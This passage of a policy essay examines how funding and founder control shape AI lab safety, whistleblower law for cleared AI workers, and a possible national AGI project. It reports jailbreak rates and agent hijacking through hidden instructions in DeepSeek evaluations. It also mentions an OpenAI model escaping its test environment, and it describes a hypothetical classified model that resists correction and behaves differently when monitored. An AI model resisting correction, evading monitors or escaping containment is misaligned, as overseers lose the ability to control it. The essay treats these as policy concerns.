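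Sutskever gave two reasons why SSI might change course. Superintelligence might take a long time to build, and there is value in letting people see powerful AI in the world. He said he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance, because people can't prepare for something they can't imagine. Patel added that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them and engineers fixed what went wrong. He couldn't think of any technology that people had made safe mainly by thinking about it.

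The head of the lab best insulated from the market had therefore come to value a practice that market pressure forces on other labs. His reasons are good, but this is also a major change in how a company might handle the most dangerous technology it could build, and it seems to have depended largely on his own thinking.

Labs funded by conviction also have to pay for computing power. Patel cited estimates that OpenAI spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. At that rate, the $3 billion SSI had raised would last six or seven months. Sutskever answered that SSI's rivals spend much of their money on serving customers and adding product features, so the gap in spending on pure research is smaller than it looks. He also argued that researchers rarely need the largest computer to show that a new idea works.

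On July 27, 2026, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and Nvidia announced a long-term partnership to expand SSI's computing power about tenfold. Press reports put Nvidia's planned investment at $5 billion, more than SSI had raised from all other investors by November 2025. Because Nvidia sells the chips, it can wait for SSI to earn revenue, but it has much less reason to be patient if SSI wants to stop scaling for a year.

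*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed all twelve companies that had published a safety framework, and SSI wasn't among them. California requires large developers to publish one, but it defines "large" partly by revenue. The lack of a published framework doesn't prove that SSI is careless, since it had only 50 employees in mid-2025 and a small lab without a powerful model has little to test. That excuse becomes weaker if the lab has ten times the computing power.

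### xAI

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven researchers. That month he also signed an open letter asking all labs to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. xAI registered as a public-benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, but had dropped that status by May 2024.

xAI is a mixed case, and it tells us more about founder control than about money. It sells its chatbot, Grok, and it raised $6 billion from BlackRock, Fidelity and other investors in December 2024. But in 2025 it had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion, so it survived on the faith of people who trusted Musk. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026 and listed on the stock market in June. Musk holds about 82% of SpaceX's votes, so the other shareholders can sell or sue but can't outvote him. All eleven of his co-founders had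 left xAI by the end of March.

xAI's safety framework describes dangers better than it deals with them. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave xAI 22% for identifying risks, the same as Google DeepMind, and only xAI and Meta had published concrete scenarios of how a disaster might happen. xAI scored 5% for its commitments on treating those risks, the lowest of the twelve.

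An early draft of xAI's framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose scores on tests of hacking skill exceeded the draft's limits. xAI published the final framework in August without those limits. It may have dropped them for other reasons, but the timing makes the framework harder to rely on. xAI also released Grok 4 without the safety report it had promised in its framework, though it published one in August.

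Grok's failures show how quickly a change can reach the public. On July 4, 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly, after complaining that it repeated the "legacy media". Its standing instructions now told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On July 8 Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction, then put it back a week later.

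Users also noticed that Grok 4 often searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI explained that the model had reasoned it had no opinions of its own and looked for its company's view. The company then instructed Grok to rely on independent analysis. Nobody had to order the model to copy its owner's politics. A much more capable model might pick up a founder's wishes in the same way, including ones the founder would never put in writing.

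xAI's restrictions on sexualised images in January 2026 worked only in part. One analysis from the first week of that month estimated that users were making about 6,700 such images an hour on X. After the company announced the restrictions, people could still make them through Grok's separate app and website, and some were still doing so in June. Musk had publicly laughed at a picture of a toaster in a bikini while the scandal was growing.

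xAI can act fast when it wants to. On July 14, 2026, a researcher reported that its programming tool, Grok Build, was uploading users' entire code collections, including secret keys, even if they had turned off data sharing. The company stopped the uploads that day. Programmers can easily take their business elsewhere, while most of the women in the images were never xAI's customers.

These failures didn't deter the American military. The Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million on July 14, 2025, six days after the Hitler posts. Officials had probably settled the deal before the posts appeared, but they went ahead with it and later put Grok on secret and top-secret networks. A state that chooses suppliers this way won't do much to correct a careless founder.

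### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the closest thing to a test of how a lab behaves without outside investors. Liang Wenfeng founded it in Hangzhou in July 2023 as an offshoot of his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had been buying AI chips for years. Venture capitalists were reluctant to fund it because they thought a quick profit unlikely. In 2024 the company said it had no immediate plans to commercialise its work. Liang set no rigid performance targets and avoided the long hours common at Chinese technology companies.

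DeepSeek's record in these years shows that freedom from investors is not enough to make a lab careful. The company signed none of the safety commitments that other companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and Stelling and colleagues found that it had no safety framework. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats. DeepSeek secured it promptly after Wiz reported it.

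The US government's testers at CAISI examined three DeepSeek models in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the models resisted malicious requests poorly, a finding Anthropic later cited, and that agents built on them were vulnerable to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American models tested. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords.

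The commerce secretary presented CAISI's results as proof that "American AI dominates", so a second evaluation is useful. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) tested two DeepSeek models released on the same day in December 2025. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Model | Plain request | Request with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.33% | 9.60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.67% | 45.33% |

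A jailbreak is a trick for getting round a model's safeguards. Speciale, a variant DeepSeek had specialised for reasoning, had the same founder and funding as the other model, yet one of the two was almost five times as easy to jailbreak. This difference suggests that DeepSeek could build reasonably good safeguards but didn't insist on them for every model it released. It also means that one bad score isn't a permanent fact about the lab.

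DeepSeek does much better on openness. It publishes its model weights, so researchers can test its models without the company's permission or goodwill. Its own reports are detailed but flattering. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents the V4 models as matching the best closed models on many measures of reasoning. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) used independent tests, some with questions that had never been public, and put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. The evaluation covered abilities and cost but included no safety results.

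Open weights also make safeguards less useful, since anyone can retrain a downloaded model to remove them. This may partly explain why DeepSeek puts less work into safeguards. The policy was fairly safe while DeepSeek's models were weak. V4 Pro solved 32% of CAISI's hacking problems, while the best American model at the time solved 71%. But DeepSeek is only months behind, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the next model, released in September, was the best open model at cyber tasks.

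Liang no longer funds DeepSeek alone. The company took $7 billion from outside investors in May 2026, raised more in October and has begun preparing to list on the stock market. His stake had fallen to 67.4% by November. Chinese company law generally requires a two-thirds majority for the biggest decisions, so if votes follow shares, he can still make them without other shareholders' support, though the government in Beijing could overrule him.

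### How OpenAI outgrew its donors

A lab funded by conviction can rely on its donors' pledges only while those donors stay patient. OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs and Sutskever as research director. Its backers pledged $1 billion, which should have protected it from commercial pressure. But by OpenAI's later account, Musk gave less than $45 million before he left in 2018, and all the other donors together gave a little over $90 million.

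In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, and Altman said it needed to do this "to pay the bills" for computing power. The company capped investors' returns, and the non-profit's board kept control. In principle this was a strong safeguard, because the board's members had no shares to protect.

On November 17, 2023, the board used its power to remove Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Sutskever voted for the removal. Hundreds of employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Sutskever apologised and joined them in demanding Altman's return, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had enough votes to remove him but could not keep him out, because OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money and on staff who could leave.

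Safety was only one part of that dispute, and a board that had explained itself better might have won. But the shift in power has lasted. In 2026 OpenAI's non-profit foundation owned 22.5% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft did. The foundation still appoints the board, but the next directors who want to remove a chief executive will remember that the last board to try it lost.

SSI, xAI and DeepSeek have all moved toward commercial funding. SSI took venture capital within months and then turned to a chip company. xAI became part of a listed company, and DeepSeek is preparing for a listing. No lab has yet stayed at the frontier for long on conviction alone. These labs' records therefore come from periods when their founders were either spending modest sums or already looking for more money.

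### What the grades can and can't measure

xAI and DeepSeek both received failing grades in the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. For each edition, the institute gathers evidence from public documents and a company questionnaire, and independent experts use it to assign letter grades. A 2025 edition used 33 indicators in six areas, from current harms to plans for controlling superintelligence.

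The method favours companies that publish their safety work. A lab that did excellent work in secret would get poor grades, and the experts have little to judge at a lab like SSI, which publishes almost nothing. The grades also depend on opinion, because no one knows how much a published plan reduces the risk of a catastrophe. Hostility to Musk probably doesn't explain xAI's failing grade, since he gave the institute $10 million in 2015 and signed the pause letter it organised.

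Stelling and colleagues judged only the frameworks, and gave xAI an overall score of 16%, the same as Nvidia and close to the median of 18%. Anthropic got 34% and OpenAI 33%. The scores measure whether a promise exists, so a company can earn marks for a threshold that is far too high or a rule it later ignores. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises inconsistently, and had been weakest on securing model weights. xAI's framework scores near the median, but the company fails when reviewers consider a wider range of evidence, and its conduct after Grok's failures suggests that the broader assessment is fairer.

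### The money or the founder?

The source of a lab's money explains less about its safety than one might expect. Anthropic and OpenAI lead both comparisons while selling products in a highly competitive market. But Cohere, which also relies on investors and business customers, had the worst framework of the twelve at 8%, and the French company Mistral failed the index and never published the framework it had promised. Commercial funding can't explain these results, since commercial labs rank at both the top and the bottom.

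State-backed labs also differ in how they handle safety. Abu Dhabi's ruling family has close ties to the AI company G42, whose framework came third with 24%. That score may be generous, because G42 had help from SaferAI, the organisation where Stelling and colleagues did their scoring. The emirate's government funds the Technology Innovation Institute, which made the same promise in Seoul but hadn't published a framework.

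The founder's beliefs are a better guide to what a lab works on. Musk, Sutskever and Altman helped found OpenAI out of similar fears, then took very different approaches. Musk has said that training AI to be "woke", by which he means to lie, is deadly, and xAI has visibly worked to change Grok's politics. Sutskever thinks the whole problem is the power of future systems, so SSI has concentrated on research and not released its models. Liang has chosen to publish openly, and all three could describe their approaches as responsible.

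The founder's power then determines what happens when he is wrong. At most labs, internal checks on the leader are weak. Stelling and colleagues found that the typical safety framework didn't mention a senior executive responsible for risk, and that only Anthropic's described such a post in detail. A commercial lab at least has investors and customers who can object, even if they mostly object to the wrong things. A founder who controls the votes and doesn't need revenue can ignore them. He could also stop work for a year after a frightening test result, which would be very hard for a company with impatient shareholders. Conviction funding therefore seems to widen the range of outcomes, and most known cases so far fall in the worse half.

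That conclusion rests on a few labs that differ in many other ways. DeepSeek works under Chinese rules that emphasise political content, and it has had fewer chips to spare for testing. SSI could still turn out to be the most careful lab.

Another concern is that, if commercial returns fade, the believers who kept paying would disproportionately be those who think the risk is low. Suppose five equally well-informed founders estimate the chance that their work ends in disaster at 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and each will continue only if their own estimate is below 15%. The two most optimistic founders carry on, even though the average estimate is 21%, which is probably closer to the truth than any one founder's guess and would lead all five to stop if they relied on it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016.

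Investors can also be too optimistic about a lab, since the most optimistic ones pay the most. But a commercial lab has to keep many people convinced, and it can lose its funding if the market becomes sceptical. A lab funded by a single believer who is rich enough has to convince only that person.

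## Whom may a worker with a security clearance warn about AI risk?

A lab that needs the support of only one government or ideological backer loses most of the outsiders who could object to its decisions. Warnings from its staff then matter more, since they are often the first to see that a model is dangerous. An employee of a commercial lab who speaks out may lose a job and valuable shares, but someone who does the same work with a security clearance can legally warn only a short list of people.

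### What an employee without a clearance may do

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that his refusal put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them came from conduct that was still legal.

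California, where most American frontier labs have their headquarters, strongly protects workers who report illegal acts. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the state's Labor Code covers workers who report a violation of any law or regulation to the government or inside their company. A federal law also lets them reveal trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation.

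Since January 2026, California's AI safety law, SB 53, has protected some workers who report a catastrophic risk, defined as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Late amendments, which Winshell (2025) criticises in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, narrowed this protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A programmer who stumbled on the same danger would not be protected. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the law would offer little help inside a government-funded programme.

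SB 53 does help other employees indirectly. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so breaching a framework violates the law. The Labor Code protects employees who report such a violation, whatever their job.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill that U.S. senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would go further by protecting AI workers who report a company's failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. It would also protect workers who report security flaws that could let a thief or a foreign state take the technology. Companies couldn't use contracts to make workers give up these rights. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, point out that the bill covers only reports made to government officials or within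 the company, and that it probably doesn't cover fears about highly speculative harms.

The break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI model shows why reports of danger need protection. Suppose an employee had realised beforehand that the model might escape its test environment, and had told a government agency. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether any law would have protected that employee. The law also tends to lag behind new technology. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, which began sharing music files in 1999. Courts were still deciding in 2005 whether its successors were legal.

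The bill had not become law by September 2026. In June, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House passed its version of the defence bill 216–212 in July, while the Senate failed in a 50–46 vote to bring its own version to the floor. The amendment was still undecided when POGO, a Washington watchdog group, reported on September 18 that the two chambers were about to negotiate a joint text.

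Even under a good statute, workers have to prove why they lost their jobs. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that few people could prove retaliation in such a case. They want Congress to make it illegal to ask workers to sign silencing agreements, because people obey such agreements even when no court would enforce them. They also want the law to state that taking back an employee's shares counts as retaliation.

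### What changes when the work is classified

Most of the special rules for classified work come from the 18 agencies of the US intelligence community, which include the NSA. DeVine (2024), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, traces their history for Congress's research service. Despite its name, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 protected nobody from retaliation. It gave employees and contractors a legal way to take an "urgent concern" to Congress:

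1. The worker takes the complaint to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it is credible, and passes credible complaints to the head of the agency.
3. The head of the agency has seven days to send the complaint to the intelligence committees of the House and Senate.
4. If the inspector general doesn't pass it on, the worker may contact the committees directly. The worker must first notify the head of the agency, through the inspector general, and follow the head's instructions on security.

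An urgent concern is a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or executive order, or deficiency in an intelligence activity that is a matter of national security. Lying to Congress and punishing someone for reporting an urgent concern also count, but a difference of opinion about policy does not. In 2019, Justice Department lawyers ruled that a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president didn't qualify, which delayed it for weeks. Since 2022, only the inspectors general have decided what is urgent.

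The definition used to require that the matter involve classified information. Congress later removed that condition, but ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, still uses the old wording in its public summary of the procedure. The problem must concern an intelligence activity, which is the harder condition for AI workers to meet. A problem with a model that analyses intercepted messages for the NSA clearly qualifies, but a problem with a model that the Energy Department trains to simulate nuclear weapons might not, even if that model is just as secret and dangerous.

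Protection from retaliation came in 2012, when President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 19. It forbids agencies to punish employees or take away their clearances for reporting, through approved channels, violations of law, gross mismanagement, waste, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A worker who suspects retaliation can ask the agency's inspector general to investigate, then ask for a review by a panel of three. The inspector general and the panel can only recommend a remedy, which the head of the agency may refuse. Congress wrote these protections into law in 2014 and extended them to contractors in 2018. An agency can defeat a complaint by showing that it would probably have taken the same action if the worker had reported nothing.

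Defence contractors outside the intelligence agencies have stronger rights under 10 U.S.C. § 4701. They may report serious problems to any member of Congress, an inspector general or the Pentagon officials who oversee their contract. If the Pentagon denies them a remedy or takes too long, they can sue their employer before a jury. But this law doesn't cover disclosures about an intelligence agency's activities or anything a contractor learned while working for one. The NSA is part of both the Pentagon and the intelligence community, so its contractors fall under the weaker rules.

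These laws protect only disclosures to approved recipients. Under the Espionage Act of 1917, someone who wilfully gives national defence information to a person not entitled to receive it faces up to ten years in prison for each count. The act has no public-interest defence, so a defendant can't win by proving that the public needed to know. In 2018 a court sentenced Reality Winner, a former NSA contractor, to five years and three months in prison for sending a news site one classified report on Russian interference in an American election.

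Secrecy also continues after a worker leaves. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence agree to submit anything they write about their work, for the rest of their lives, to officials who check it for secrets before anyone else may see it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, skipped this prepublication review when he published a book about the fall of Saigon. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take all his earnings from the book, even though the government hadn't argued that it contained any secrets. A researcher who left a classified AI lab would probably need permission to publish a paper on alignment if it drew on work done there.

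### Why courts rarely review a lost clearance

The Supreme Court set the main rule in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine base in Washington state. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking, then dismissed him because his job required one. He appealed to the board that hears federal employees' complaints.

The Court ruled 5–3 that the board could check whether the job really needed a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but couldn't decide whether Egan deserved a clearance. Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that a clearance is a prediction about whether someone will keep secrets, which outsiders are badly placed to make. He added that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance". Officials may therefore act on doubts they couldn't prove at a trial.

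Egan wasn't a whistleblower, but lower courts have applied the ruling to people who say they were. In *Hesse v. Department of State* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the same board couldn't examine whether the State Department had suspended an employee's clearance to punish him for whistleblowing. To decide that, the board would have had to judge whether the department's security reasons were genuine.

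Congress made this kind of retaliation illegal in 2014, but DeVine notes that the statute rules out judicial review and gives the victim no right to sue. Courts still hear some claims that an agency violated the Constitution. Otherwise the decision usually stays within the executive branch, so a clearance is a convenient tool for punishing dissent. An agency can suspend a contractor's clearance instead of firing them, and the employer can truthfully say that it has no work for someone who isn't allowed into the building.

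### A warning and five possible listeners

Suppose a contractor is testing a classified model for the NSA. She finds that the model quietly restores its old behaviour when operators try to correct it, and does so less often when it detects monitoring. Her managers tell her to carry on because deployment is due next week.

Her finding may not qualify as a protected disclosure. Managers could call it a technical disagreement, and the rules don't cover management disputes. The danger is serious, but she may struggle to show that it is "substantial and specific". A federal appeals court said in 2010 that this depends partly on how likely the harm is and how soon it would come, and AI experts disagree widely about both. Her best argument may be the presidential memorandum of June 2026, which requires agencies to make sure their AI is controllable. If her managers are ignoring that instruction,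 her complaint is more than a difference of opinion.

The table assumes that her disclosure does qualify.

| Listener | Protection | Penalty she risks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | The law forbids retaliation | An illegal loss of job or clearance that she can't challenge in court |
| Inspector general | The law forbids retaliation, and the inspector general must normally keep her name confidential | An illegal loss of job or clearance that she can't challenge in court |
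| Intelligence committee | The law forbids retaliation if she follows the required steps | Loss of protection, and perhaps of her clearance, if she skips a step |
| Cleared colleague | None specific to whistleblowers | Nothing if the colleague may see the work, otherwise loss of clearance and possible prosecution |
| Journalist | None | Loss of clearance and up to ten years in prison per count |

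**Supervisor.** Since 2022 the law has protected contractors who report to a supervisor in their chain of command or at the agency they work for, up to the agency's head. This is the worker's quickest option, and a senior official could stop the deployment that day. But each person she approaches may face the same deadline as the managers who ignored her.

**Inspector general.** An inspector general can demand documents and question her managers. If the complaint goes to the inspector general for the whole intelligence community, the Director of National Intelligence can block an investigation to protect vital security interests, but must explain why to the intelligence committees within seven days. The larger problem is that the model goes into use in seven days, while the inspector general and the agency head together have 21 days to get a credible complaint to Congress.

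**Congressional committee.** A recent case shows how long it can take to reach Congress. In May 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence. KRDO, a Colorado news station, reported that the acting inspector general found one allegation not credible and couldn't assess the other. The employee still had the right to go to the committees, but needed Gabbard's instructions on how to do that securely. The inspector general's office asked for them at least once a month.

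The complaint reached senior members of Congress on February 2, 2026. *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* (Klepper, 2026) reported that Gabbard's office denied holding it up. Gabbard said her acting general counsel had never told her that instructions were due. Three weeks later the employee still didn't have them, according to a letter from two senior Democrats (*Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint*, Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The complaint may have had no merit, but an official accused of wrongdoing was able to delay it for months by doing nothing.

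The contractor also has to choose the right committee. The law protects disclosures to the intelligence committees or their members. It doesn't list the armed services committees, which oversee most of the Pentagon's AI, or her own senator, unless that senator sits on the intelligence committee.

**Cleared colleague.** Someone with a clearance may see a secret at that level only if they also have an official reason to see it, known as a "need to know". The contractor can freely discuss the problem with others testing the same model, but she commits a security violation if she asks a friend on another secret programme whether they have seen the same behaviour. The best person to ask might be an alignment researcher at the company that built the model, but if that researcher has no clearance, telling them could be as serious a crime as telling a reporter.

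A worker with a clearance could try to warn the public through a journalist without revealing anything classified, for example by saying only that an agency was ignoring a control problem. Officials could still claim that the problem's existence was classified, or that she should have submitted her statement for review first. Publicity may be the fastest way to stop a deployment, but a foreign government could also learn from it which American system was unreliable.

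### What happened to earlier dissenters

In July 1945 Leo Szilard wrote a petition asking President Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless the United States had first published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. He and 69 colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory signed it. They were all cleared to know about the bomb, and Szilard sent the petition through official channels. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it for about a week before it reached the War Department on August 1. Truman was abroad, and there is no evidence that he saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6.

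Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, discouraged Edward Teller from circulating Szilard's petition there. After the war the Army refused to let Szilard publish it. His experience shows that officials can obey every rule and still delay a secret warning until it is useless, though a faster petition might not have changed Truman's mind. The signatories objected to how the government would use a working weapon, which is a moral and political question. Officials may find it harder to dismiss evidence that an AI system is faulty.

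In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisory committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight members who attended advised against it, partly because they doubted that the existing design would work and partly because such a bomb could kill so many civilians. In January 1950, after reading advice on both sides, Truman ordered the work to go ahead. A new design solved the technical problem the following year.

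Unlike Szilard, the advisers got a real hearing before the decision, but Truman overruled them. He may have been right, since Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb and might not have stopped. The public couldn't weigh in because the advice was secret.

In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance, partly over his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The charges also included his past links to communists and his lies to security officers about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. A panel found him loyal but voted 2–1 against restoring the clearance, and in June 1954 the commission agreed by 4–1. His consulting contract had one day left, so the government could have let it expire instead.

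The commission said that its decision rested on Oppenheimer's character and associations, not on his advice about the bomb. He had lied, and a cautious official could have refused him a clearance for that. But the government had known about most of this in 1947, when the commission confirmed his clearance. Isidor Rabi had opposed the hydrogen bomb even more strongly, and he kept his clearance and succeeded Oppenheimer as chair. So advisers didn't lose their clearances for dissent alone, but dissent gave Oppenheimer's powerful enemies a motive to reopen his old file. Most people who have held a clearance for years have something in their file that could be used against them. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer died, the Energy Department vacated the decision because the process had been unfair.

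Thomas Drake's case is closest to the example of the NSA contractor. Drake, a senior NSA official, believed that the agency was wasting over a billion dollars on a surveillance system called Trailblazer and had rejected a cheaper one with better privacy protections. From 2001 he took his concerns to his superiors, to inspectors general and to staff of the congressional intelligence committees. A classified report by the Pentagon's inspector general supported much of the criticism, and the NSA later abandoned Trailblazer.

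Drake also began writing to a reporter at *The Baltimore Sun*, and says he told her nothing classified. The FBI raided his home in 2007. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, including five under the Espionage Act for keeping classified documents, and he faced up to 35 years in prison. Their case collapsed the next year. Drake pleaded guilty to misusing an NSA computer, a misdemeanour, and served no prison time. By then he had lost his career and was working in an Apple store.

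Drake's case shows that a whistleblower can be largely right, use every official channel and still be ruined. Using those channels may not have caused his prosecution, because investigators were looking for the source of a different leak, to *The New York Times*. But John Crane, a former official in the Pentagon inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues had given investigators the names of people who had complained. The case began before Directive 19, which would have given Drake somewhat better protection against losing his clearance.

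### The case for strict rules

A worker inside a secret programme usually sees only part of it. The contractor in the example may not know that another team has deliberately trained the model to resist correction, to test whether monitors notice. If she reports her fears to an inspector general and is wrong, an investigation can clear up the mistake. But once she tells a newspaper, the agency can't make the information secret again, and may be unable to correct the story without revealing more.

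LawAI notes that an overly broad whistleblower law could protect people who publish warnings containing details that help criminals or foreign powers reproduce a dangerous capability. Such a law could also let a company obtain its rivals' secrets by hiring their staff.

Officials also have good reason to remove people quickly on weak evidence. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nearly nine years while holding a clearance, and at least ten of the agency's sources died as a result. An AI worker with the right access could copy a model's weights in far less time. If a judge could delay every suspension, a spy might file a safety complaint to keep that access.

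These reasons justify tight limits on telling the press, but they do much less to justify weak protection for people who tell an inspector general or a committee with clearances, since telling them doesn't give the secret to an enemy. Weak protection may even cause leaks. DeVine observes that workers who don't trust the official process are more likely to go around it. Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor who gave thousands of documents to journalists in 2013, said that the official channels didn't protect contractors, and he cited Drake's treatment as a warning. Contractors got specific protection from retaliation in 2018.

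### What better rules could fix

The contractor's first problem is that her managers can ignore her. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a dissent channel that must resolve complaints, whereas some existing channels, such as the State Department's, mainly ensure that leaders hear dissenting views. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants, a panel of three reviews a dissenting technical opinion. Ideally its members understand the subject and come from outside the dissenter's chain of command, and the dissenter can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let a surrogate argue the case so the dissenter could stay anonymous.

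Resolving a worker's objection can mean rejecting it. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, argued that the plant should shut until its owner proved it could survive earthquakes on newly discovered faults. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected his view the next year, but it published the case, so outside experts could judge the reasoning. A secret AI programme could also give dissenters a written answer, but only people with clearances could check it. Dissenters would also find it hard to stay anonymous if only four people had seen the test at issue.

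A dissent panel would be too slow for a deployment due next week, or for a model that is already escaping. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants any member of the technical staff to be able to halt a training run at once, with longer halts needing more senior approval. Toyota similarly lets any factory worker stop the production line. A spy or saboteur could abuse this power, but an hour's delay does limited damage. The power is also compatible with secrecy, because a worker can use it without telling anyone outside the programme. It should cover deployments too, since the contractor's model has finished its training.

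Neither reform would help much if an agency could then punish the worker by taking away her clearance. POGO points out that national security whistleblowers often have to appeal to the agency they accuse of retaliation. In *Egan* the Supreme Court left Congress room to provide otherwise, so Congress could let a court decide whether the agency was retaliating. To ease fears about spies, the court could award lost pay without ordering the agency to restore access. A vindictive agency could still get rid of a critic, but it would have to defend its reasons to a judge and compensate her.

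Other gaps need only small changes to the law:

- **Delay on the way to Congress:** Congress could publish standing instructions for contacting its committees securely, so that an official who is the subject of a complaint couldn't hold it up.
- **Exposure:** The present confidentiality rule binds inspectors general but not other officials who learn the whistleblower's name. POGO's *Fact Sheet Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* proposes rights that a whistleblower could enforce against anyone who knowingly reveals it.
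- **Uncertain danger:** Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting contractors who reasonably believe that their disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. They would no longer have to prove a "substantial and specific" danger, which is very difficult when nobody knows how a model will behave.
- **Untested channels:** The federal office that handles whistleblower complaints says it is "untested" whether the law protects people who use a dissent channel. Congress could name these channels in the statute.

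The most contested remedy is a public-interest defence to the Espionage Act. Gabbard introduced a bill to create one in 2020, as a member of Congress. Canada's secrecy law has a narrow version that generally requires people to try official channels first, unless they must act immediately to prevent death or serious injury. A similar American rule might protect the contractor if an inspector general and a committee had both ignored her, or if there was no time to warn them. She would still have to persuade a court that the danger had been real after she was arrested.

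## Would one national project be safer than several companies?

A government that funds frontier AI has to choose between supporting several rival labs, as the Pentagon does with aircraft makers, and merging them into one national project. Supporters of a merger mostly want better security and less hurry among American labs. Opponents mostly fear what a few officials could do with sole control of the country's most powerful AI.

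### The case for merging the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a national project. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expected the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the leading labs would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), without officials needing to seize anything. They might form a joint venture that dealt with the Pentagon much as Boeing does, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. By December 2026 officials were reportedly holding back some models, but no labs had merged.

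Aschenbrenner's safety argument is mainly about time. Suppose the best American lab is two months ahead of its nearest American competitor and six months ahead of the best Chinese lab. If the leading lab pauses to investigate a worrying test result, another American company overtakes it after two months. A merged project could pause for nearly six months and still be first. He calls this spending the lead, and fears that competing labs would keep racing. He admits he isn't confident a government project would handle such decisions competently either.

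A merger would also leave fewer developers who could cause a disaster. If five labs each had an independent 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous model, the chance that at least one would lose control would be about 23%. But the labs use similar methods, so their failures probably wouldn't be independent. If either all five labs would lose control or none would, the overall risk would be 5% with or without a merger.

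People often cite the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* as official support for a national project. All 12 commissioners approved the report, and its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which makes suppliers fill those orders before all others. This plan would speed up several companies at once without merging them or ending their competition, so it wouldn't provide the extra time that Aschenbrenner hopes for.

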